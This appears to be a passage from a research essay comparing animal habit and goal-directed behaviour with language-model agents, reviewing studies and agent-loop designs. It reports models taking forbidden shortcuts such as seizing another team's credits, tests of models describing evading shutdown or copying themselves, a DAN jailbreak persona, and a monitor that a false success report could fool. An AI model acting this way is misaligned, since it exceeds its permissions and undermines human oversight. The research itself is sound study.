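Here π is the probability of each action, and τ sets how random the choices are. They take this relation as a reason to think that a capable model may encode values. But the formula gives "values" for any set of probabilities. In the earlier chess example, where a base model gave a sound move a probability of 0.7 and a blunder 0.3, the formula makes the sound move worth 0.85τ more than the blunder, which only restates how often people play each move.

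A better test would change what an outcome is worth without changing how likely it is. For example, researchers could ask a model to give a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. A signal that predicts whether a line of reasoning is correct should stay the same, while a signal for what the model is trying to achieve should reverse. If researchers removed the second signal, the model should still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones but no longer favour the kind it was asked for. It would then resemble the patients who could squeeze a grip as hard as instructed but did not squeeze harder for more money.

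*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this test. The experimenters had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to do from each of a set of pairs, and inferred from the choices how strongly each model favoured each task. They then fitted a probe to predict these preferences from the hidden state. The resulting direction predicted choices between new tasks, and the activation along it changed when the model's evaluation of a task changed. Steering the models along this direction altered their choices.

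That is better evidence of something like wanting than a signal that predicts correct answers. But the direction's sign flipped when the model took on an evil persona, so the preferences may belong to the character the model is playing. The experiments also don't show whether fine-tuning created the direction, and steering can't show how much the model normally relies on it.

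## Behavioural tests: pursuing an outcome or repeating a rewarded action

Devaluation separates goal-directed actions from habits in rats by changing what the rat wants, so that the trained action no longer gets it. A similar test should be easier to run on a language model, because its goal is usually written in the prompt. Experimenters can change only the goal and see whether the model still does what earned a reward in training.

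If the argument from the brain is right, reinforcement fine-tuning should make a model follow its current goal more closely. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, but most studies of goal pursuit in language models test only finished models.

### Changing the task but not the situation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, made this comparison in three text-based environments. An agent moves household objects in ALFWorld, carries out simple experiments in ScienceWorld, and buys products in WebShop. The researchers took situations from partway through a task and replaced the written instructions with ones that made the next recorded action wrong. They kept the record of earlier moves and the description of the surroundings the same. For example, if the original task was to buy a blue product and the new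 task is to buy a red one, clicking "blue" counts as persisting with the old task.

As in a devaluation test, the model has to choose before it gets any feedback that the old action no longer works. Liu and colleagues also replayed each situation to confirm that the new task was still possible.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with GRPO in each environment. They then tested it on 458 replaced tasks, with five responses to each. The table shows how often the model chose the old task's action.

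| Environment | Before this training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with an added objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.37% | 12.55% | 8.57% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.48% | 2.56% | 1.12% |
| WebShop | 10.00% | 34.77% | 28.37% |

Ordinary training raised persistence in every environment, by about 11, 2 and 25 percentage points. Most responses still did not repeat the old action, though they were not necessarily right for the new task.

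The raw rates may exaggerate how habitual the model became. Training makes successful actions more common, and a model that rarely takes an action under the old task will also rarely take it under the new one. Suppose a model clicks "blue" 20% of the time when the task asks for blue and 10% when it asks for red. After training, it does so 90% and 35% of the time. The trained model clicks "blue" more often when asked for red, but changing the task now cuts its clicks on "blue" by 61%, compared with 50% before training. Experimenters avoid this problem with rats by comparing a devalued food with one that is still worth having. The equivalent here would be to compare how often each model takes the same action under the old and new tasks.

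Attention gives some separate evidence that the model came to rely less on the task. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model attended less to the words of the task and more to the current observation in all three environments. But later tokens may carry information about the task, so a model can also use it indirectly, which is why Liu and colleagues tested behaviour.

Supervised fine-tuning can also have this effect. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on recorded episodes, its persistence rose to 21.1% in ALFWorld and 10.2% in ScienceWorld, but fell slightly to 8.6% in WebShop. Across seven models, supervised fine-tuning also reduced attention to the task, typically in about three-quarters of the units that compute attention. The two kinds of training used different amounts of data, so we can't tell from these figures which has the stronger effect.

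Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict the recorded action from the situation alone. If it has just carried a phone to an open safe, the next action is probably to put the phone in the safe, and the model can predict that without checking the task. Reward has a similar limitation, because a model that checks the task gets the same score as one that only follows the situation if both succeed.

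The added objective trains the model to distinguish between tasks. It takes some of the responses that scored below their group's average, places each under a similar but different task, and makes it less probable there too. This removed about a quarter of the increase in persistence in WebShop, a third in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld. On kinds of task the model had not trained on, its success rate was 59.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 46.7% after ordinary training, and about four points higher in each of the other two environments. So how much a model persists depends partly on the details of its training.

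Liu and colleagues also tested five released models without a usable task, replacing it with "xxxx" and letting each model either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, but only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

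Acting without a task could be a habit or a sensible guess based on the earlier moves. But some guesses were poor. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user had not stated a goal, assumed the user wanted grey curtains because the model itself had just selected grey, and bought them.

Liu and colleagues trained another model on examples that began by repeating the task, but even this did not always help. The model correctly wrote that two phones should go in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This resembles the behaviour of the patients with frontal damage who can explain a rule and then act against it.

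### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an experiment closer to the original. They want to know when a machine can provide evidence about a human psychiatric condition, and use compulsive behaviour as an example. Their design has five parts:

1. Train an agent with rewards to respond to cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
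2. Make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Test the agent without feedback.
4. Test whether it knows which response earns which outcome.
5. Switch off the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response, and repeat the test.

If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the other results can help explain why.

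| Possible cause | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns what | After switching off the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little difference | Impaired | Continues responding |
| Excessive habit | Continues responding only after long training | Intact | Stops responding |

In the second step, the outcome has to lose its value without the agent performing the trained response, as in the rat experiments. Researchers can do this by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless, but the model's training text may describe how people behave in such experiments, which the model could imitate. The last step is the most informative because the input stays the same, so the model can't be reacting to a new description. But this step works only if researchers can find separate parts of the model for habit and goal-directed control,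 and fine-tuning typically changes weights throughout a single network.

#### The told copy

A trained model might behave in a new way only because its training history makes that behaviour a likely continuation, as the start of a story makes some endings likely. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber propose a control called the told copy, which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of them in its prompt. Researchers give the told copy the same test as the trained model.

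If the told copy behaves the same way, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from that of reading about it. If it behaves differently, training has produced something that those descriptions did not, provided the copy can use such a description on some other task. This condition is needed because a small model may fail to use any description.

The same control could help explain Liu and colleagues' results. Researchers could show the original Qwen3-4B a series of successful shopping trips before giving it a replaced task. If it then clicked "blue" as often as the trained model, imitation of the pattern would be enough to explain the persistence.

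#### A learned character

Rewards can also strengthen a character that the model learned from text. Schulz and Scheuber cite a model that developers had rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its written reasoning began to mention characters such as DAN, a persona people had used to get chatbots to ignore their rules. A model rewarded for finishing programming tasks might similarly start to play a stubborn programmer.

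The told copy doesn't rule this out. Researchers could instead tell an untrained copy to play the character and see whether it behaves like the trained model. They could also take the trained model and remove an internal feature linked to the character. If the behaviour remains, that feature probably isn't responsible for it.

For Schulz and Scheuber, a learned character is a serious rival explanation because it could imitate a human condition without sharing its cause. This explanation matters less if the question is only whether the system pursues an outcome, since a character that changes its actions when the goal changes would pass a devaluation test. But the goal might disappear if another prompt brought out a different character.

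#### What the published studies tested

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text ran a test that ruled out extrapolation from that text. The problem did not arise in nine of the 43, because the agents had never been trained on text or every condition used the same input.

The audit included their own preprint, which compared pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This suggests that rewards affect a model differently when its actions control them, much as they do in animals. But they did not run a told copy, so they class the result as untested.

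### Actions that no longer help

Experimenters can also keep the goal the same and change whether an action helps to achieve it. This is closer to contingency degradation, in which pressing the lever no longer affects the chance of getting food.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten released models routine computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was too small. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs where it was useful and about 0.5% of runs where it was useless.

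The models also responded to obstacles. When the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if it was blocked. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Models that took a shortcut had usually tried the official procedure first.

This is good evidence that the models' choices depended on what an action would achieve. However, two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The study also can't show that reward training caused the behaviour, because a base model imitating an office worker might also take a shortcut only when it helps.

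In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were among the best available, but three-quarters of its mistakes took it towards the key.

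In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised route. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the bias could come from pretraining. The study did not include an earlier version of the model that could show whether reward training strengthened the bias.

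An action based on a mistaken belief can also look like a habit. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since more than one direction is often equally good, but the model may sometimes have been pursuing the goal with a poor map. Similarly, a rat that has never eaten a food while full may act on an outdated estimate of its worth.

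### Drifting away from a goal

A language model can also continue an earlier pattern without a change to its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The models' main goal was to reduce emissions, but they had instructions to make profits first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund was large enough.

The models tended to carry on as before more often when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 periods, when the record was more than 90,000 tokens long. In the hardest condition, it showed only a slight failure to sell the old ones. In general, the models were worse at selling stocks that no longer fit the goal than at choosing new ones.

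Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted from the goal because the instructions were far back in the text. They replaced the first phase with a filler message of the same length, and drift mostly fell. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings. The more random replies there were, the more the models failed to act on the goal afterwards. This suggests that the models copied the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

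This resembles the view that repetition alone can form a habit, except that the pattern is in the prompt, so clearing the prompt would remove it. Arike and colleagues used models from 2024 and did not compare any model before and after reward training. Current models may drift much less on tasks of this length.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Poor results don't necessarily mean that a model isn't pursuing a goal, since it may lack the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities:

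goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result expected from its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and a separate test shows that the model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

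Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before continuing. Encouraging instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, but it still performed below what its abilities allowed.

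A low score could reflect another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. They did not compare any model before and after such training.

A high score doesn't rule out habit either. A rat that presses a lever efficiently from habit would score 1 as long as it still wanted the food. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem for another of their metrics, the number of times a model measures a block. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could mean either that a model was persistent or that it was stuck in a loop.

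### Whether reward training leads to instrumental goals

Instrumental goals are steps that are useful for almost any goal, such as getting more resources or avoiding being switched off. If reinforcement fine-tuning makes models pursue outcomes, it might also make them pursue instrumental goals more often. He et al. (2025) designed InstrumentalEval to investigate this. Its 76 tasks give a model the chance to describe evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour, and another model judges the responses.

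In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the test on one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at different stages of its training. This let them compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues did with theirs.

| Stage of training | Responses judged to show instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
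| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise by step 200 amounts to six of the 76 tasks, and the rate at step 175 was 34.2%, so the peak may be noise. The later fall is clearer. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, instrumental reasoning disappeared from responses to 13 tasks and appeared in responses to 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

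The size of the fall is less certain. The judge's average score fell only from 0.30 to 0.22, and a second judge disagreed with the first on nearly a third of the responses on average. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long reasoning before the answer.

These results do not support a general claim that reward training increases instrumental goals. But they come from written responses by one family of models, trained with rewards for checkable answers. Such training may give models few opportunities to learn that avoiding shutdown is useful. Training on long tasks with limited resources could have a different effect.

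### Why success at long tasks isn't enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), leading models' time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

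A model that completes a very long task must usually recover from mistakes and keep its work consistent, so a simple habit, such as giving one fixed response to one cue, is an unlikely explanation. But a more flexible routine could explain much of its success. In programming, for example, a model might run the tests, read the error, change the code and repeat. Each step depends on the latest result, so the routine can handle unfamiliar problems without the model working out what the user wants.

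Greater reliability could extend a model's time horizon. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, a model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of failing each hour. A model with a 24-hour time horizon has only about a 2.8% chance, because 0.972 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 0.5. A model could lower its failure rate this much by following a routine more reliably or by getting better at choosing actions for their outcomes, and its time horizon wouldn't show which.

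The kinds of task that models do well on don't settle the question either. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. One would expect these results if training had taught models to do whatever passes a check, but also if models try to do what the user wants and lack good judgement.

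The usual long task can't separate these explanations because the goal stays the same, so repeating a trained routine also serves it. Experimenters could change the goal partway through. For example, after a model has spent hours making a program faster, the user could say that speed no longer matters and the program must use less memory. A model pursuing the new goal should drop optimisations that use extra memory, even if they increased speed. If researchers ran the same test before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, they could see whether the training had made the model better at adapting to a new goal or only better at continuing with the old one.

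## What sets and sustains goals when a language model runs as an agent

A language model running as an agent receives its goal as text. If the user changes the goal partway through a long task, the new goal also arrives as text. An ordinary program keeps the model working by repeatedly sending it the record so far and prompting it for the next step. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on this text and this program as well as on the model's weights, and reinforcement fine-tuning changes only the weights.

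### One run of an agent

Anthropic describes a short run of its programming agent, Claude Code, after a user asks it to fix the failing tests in a file:

1. The program sends the model the request, with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model asks to run the tests. The program runs them and adds the result, three failures, to the text.
3. The program sends the longer text back. The model asks to read the file and its tests, and the program adds their contents.
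4. The model asks for an edit and another test run. All three tests pass.
5. The model writes that it has fixed the bug. Because this message doesn't ask for a tool, the program ends the run.

GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the program in a similar product as "purely mechanical". The program runs the tools that the model selects and then calls the model again, and the model determines when to stop.

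The goal lasts from one call to the next because the program running the model keeps resending it. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, sends the conversation history with every request, so the server doesn't need to store earlier ones. Codex also gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, which becomes part of the history. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Part of that version is encrypted, so people can't read everything the agent carries forward.

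The table compares this loop with an animal's search for food. The middle column is approximate because the same brain circuits take part in several of these jobs.

| Job | In an animal | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Hunger or a cue | The program sends a request as text |
| Giving an outcome its worth | Remembered value for the animal's present state | The text states the goal, and the weights determine how the model interprets it |
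| Selecting an action | Loops between the cortex and basal ganglia | The weights |
| Persisting | Dopamine's effect on effort, among other things | The text holds the plan, the weights produce the next attempt, and the program may restart the model |
| Stopping | Fullness or a more urgent need | The weights, or a limit in the program |

A user can also limit how many turns an agent takes or how much money it spends. With a limit of two turns, the example run would have ended before the edit. This differs from an animal losing interest in food, because the program would have stopped calling the model without any change in the goal's value.

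### Keeping the model going

Some programs prompt a model to continue when it stops early. In GitHub's autopilot mode, if the model stops without marking the task as complete, the program adds a message telling it to keep working. The message adds no information about the task. It works rather like the prompts that get some patients with basal ganglia damage to act, except that a program sends it instead of a person.

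Claude Code has a more elaborate version, in which the user writes a condition for success. Anthropic explains that each time the working model finishes a turn, a second model reads the condition and the conversation and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. If not yet met, the program starts another turn and gives the working model the second model's reason as guidance. The second model can't run commands or open files, so a convincing but false report of success could end the work too early.

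Much of an agent's persistence can come from the program that runs the model. Suppose a task takes 50 turns and the model has a 5% chance of stopping too soon at each one. Without restarts, it finishes only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If the program restarts it every time it stops, and the interruptions do no other harm, it always finishes. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a test of the whole agent can't measure how persistent the model is by itself.

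An agent can also lose its goal when a program shortens the conversation by summarizing it. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the program inserts into every request. A hungry animal's body keeps producing the hunger signal, so the animal doesn't need such a reminder.

### Starting without a person

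People often no longer need to type each request to an agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes agents that start at fixed times or in response to events, with nobody present. In one example, an agent checks for bug reports every hour and keeps working until it has dealt with each one. Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) quotes Peter Steinberger's advice to other programmers: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents."

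A system like this can start work without a new request, although the language model inside it still runs only when it receives input. The hourly check is unlike hunger, which depends on what the body lacks, because it runs whether or not anyone has reported a bug. An agent that starts when a report arrives does respond to a change in the world, but this is more like an animal responding to a cue than to a need. Whether the trigger is a clock or a report, a person chose it and wrote the instruction that follows.

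### What an agent lacks during use

An agent normally receives no reward signal while it works. The three failed tests help the model choose its next step, but no training procedure turns them into a score that makes the model more or less likely to repeat what it just did. The judgement "not yet met" also affects the model only because the model reads it. Dopamine's role in learning therefore has no close equivalent during use, although a program that restarts the model helps sustain effort.

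The weights also normally stay fixed. If an agent discovers on Monday that the tests need a particular setting, it won't know this on Tuesday unless a program supplies Monday's conversation or a note about it. Claude Code can supply either. The agent still has to read what it learned, whereas a well-practised rat can press a lever without first recalling its past experience.

Developers could remove both of these differences. In the loops that Bolin and Anthropic describe, only files and the conversation, in full or shortened form, carry over. A system that also updated its weights according to how well its work turned out would have a reward signal and lasting learning during use. It could form new habits as it worked, and tests from before its release would become a poorer guide to its behaviour. But the reward would still come from a measure someone else had chosen, unless the system had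 needs of its own.

Agents also lack anything like hunger. A rat that fills up on sucrose wants it less, but fixing a hundred bugs doesn't make the next fix worth less to an agent. The worth of an outcome changes when someone changes the text. This is an advantage because a user can tell an agent in one sentence that speed no longer matters, whereas a rat usually has to taste a food while full before it works less for it. The agent may still carry on with its old task, however, as some models did in the tests with replaced instructions.

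### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that brains and language model agents differ mainly in where control happens. Brains evolved to control behaviour, and prediction developed because it improves control. Developers of language model agents first train a model to predict text, then build a program around it that turns its outputs into actions. The paper calls the boundary between the learned model and this program the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body, but makes no claim about minds.

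According to the paper, the brain has many layers of control, and new layers usually adjust older ones without replacing them. For example, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture and breathing, and slower systems such as the basal ganglia and cortex act on the body through these circuits. Each layer keeps its own internal state, and the layers constantly exchange signals. In an agent, by contrast, the model and the program can exchange information only as text or a similar code.

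This has advantages. People's writing already contains solutions and corrections they found by acting, so the model doesn't have to rediscover them. Tools can do calculations exactly, and developers can record the model's actions or block them before they run. But blocking an action doesn't remove the goal. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code blocks a tool request, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed.

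The separation between the model and the program that runs it also causes problems. Small changes in the format of a prompt or a tool's description can change what the agent does, and a badly designed program can make a capable model perform poorly. The program can respond to the model's uncertainty only if a designer has arranged for the model to express it, whereas an animal's uncertainty and arousal affect its choices directly. A model trained mostly on records of people's actions may also be poor at predicting the effects of its own, and small errors can build up over a long task.

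Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't remove the cut, because the cut is about where control happens when the system runs. A model trained entirely by reinforcement learning could still depend on an outside program for its memory and permissions. But training on long sequences of tool use can move some control into the weights, since the model learns which tool to use, how to recover from errors and when to stop. In the example run, the model itself stopped after the tests passed. The paper predicts that this shift will continue, which would make agents more robust but leave fewer points where people can easily monitor and restrict them.

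Recent results give less reason to worry about errors building up. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for such proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), newer models completed the same task in 30 hours. These results show that an agent with a strong Cartesian cut can pursue one goal through a very long task. But Lean rejects invalid steps, so a mistake in one proof can't go unnoticed and undermine the next. According to the paper, the design should work well on this kind of task, and success at it doesn't show how agents handle long tasks without a reliable checker.

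### Adding a steering subsystem

According to the steering-subsystem view, developers can add goal pursuit to a predictor. It includes three forms of steering, and the two weaker ones roughly match model-free and model-based control. In the strongest form, the system represents a specific goal, such as starting a business, and works backwards from it to smaller goals.

On this view, explicit goals are useful because they let a system break hard problems into sub-goals. They are risky for the same reason, since preventing people from interfering is a useful sub-goal for many plans. But if the goal is written in plain language, people may be able to make the system safe by getting the steering part right, which should be easier than controlling everything the predictor has learned.

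Current agents fit much of this description. Claude Code's success condition is an explicit goal, and the model that checks whether it has been met steers the model doing the work, which is usually more capable. Models also find sub-goals that nobody wrote down. In the office tasks described earlier, they took forbidden shortcuts much more often when the official procedure was blocked.

A clearly written goal is easier to inspect than a set of weights, but it may not be enough to make an agent safe, because the weights affect how the model interprets the goal and what it does to reach it. The weights may also contain tendencies that the written goal doesn't mention. The model that often picked up a useless key on its way across a grid may be an example.

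### Whether modules add up to an agent

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* gives reasons to doubt that developers can build robust agency by joining separate parts for perception, planning and action. It compares this approach with early computer vision. In the decades after the 1960s, researchers wrote separate programs to find edges, estimate shape from shading and detect motion. They hoped to combine these into a system that could see, but the results were brittle. Agency may be even harder to build, because animals pursue goals over long periods and balance those that conflict.

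One of the article's examples is that nobody can yet trust a language model agent to submit a grant proposal through a government website. After the Fermat proof, it would be unwise to base the argument on examples like this. The comparison with vision also has a weakness, since computer vision did eventually succeed, largely because researchers stopped assembling hand-written parts and trained whole networks on the task. Training a language model on the results of entire tool-using tasks is a step toward the same approach.

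The point about conflicting goals is stronger. The Fermat proof had one fixed goal and a clear test of success. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician Mumford (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and had to both make money and meet employees' requests. After someone jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claude ordered a whole supply, which didn't sell, and it ran out of money. Later models may do better, but the article predicts this kind of failure.

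Results from multi-agent systems are similar. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof using general tools and a shared database, all working towards the same result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals.

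Mumford's simpler comparison is that language models lack a frontal lobe. They provide what people request but don't act for themselves. People take about 20 years to develop adult planning, as the connections to their frontal lobes mature. The comparison fits a chatbot answering a question better than an agent that works for 11 days. The agent's text and program now do some of what a frontal lobe does, such as keeping track of a plan.

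### Whether it matters where the goal is

One reply to all of these doubts is that a goal is defined by what it does, so its location doesn't matter. Someone with a poor memory who writes "renew passport" in a notebook, and acts on it whenever they read it, has the goal of renewing their passport. If an agent reads its goal on every call, chooses actions that lead to it, and changes its actions when the goal changes, the whole system has that goal, even if the weights alone don't.

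Chai and Railton give this reply some theoretical support. They describe an agent's main capacities as a "functional kind", a set of abilities that together let a system pursue goals. By this standard, even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust is a limited agent.

The reply holds only if the text controls what the model does. Jia (2026) tested this in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* by having models choose one of six responses, such as picking an option, refusing or deferring. The right response depended on one piece of information in the prompt. A model with 32 billion weights chose correctly 99.8% of the time with that information and 3.7% of the time without it, even though the rest of the prompt was intact.

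In another experiment, Jia replaced the deciding information with information from an unrelated case, and GPT-5.4-mini followed the replacement 95.8% of the time. So text can strongly control a model's actions, even when it comes from the wrong case. But these were short tasks in which the text pointed almost directly to the response. They don't show that a goal would keep its influence through hours of work, and Jia doesn't claim that the models are agents.

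Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different meanings of "having a goal". *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls a single language model in a loop with tools "highly agentic" while denying that it has any judgement, so it uses the weakest meaning, in which the system behaves as if it had a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour. The reply about function and the steering-subsystem view both use a stronger meaning, in which the system chooses actions for their expected outcomes. *The Cartesian Cut* is compatible with the whole agent doing this, but asks which part is in control.

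The Transmitter uses the most demanding meaning, in which a system takes up, sustains and adapts goals by itself. The philosopher Johannes Jaeger sets a similar standard. His interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, focuses on the ability of living things to judge which problems are worth solving. Chai and Railton note that people and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans.

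Agents do make some judgements of this kind. If a user just says "improve this codebase", the model has to decide which problems matter. It decides using what it learned from people's writing and from the scores in its training. Nothing happens to the model if it chooses badly, whereas an animal goes hungry if it keeps choosing the wrong problems.
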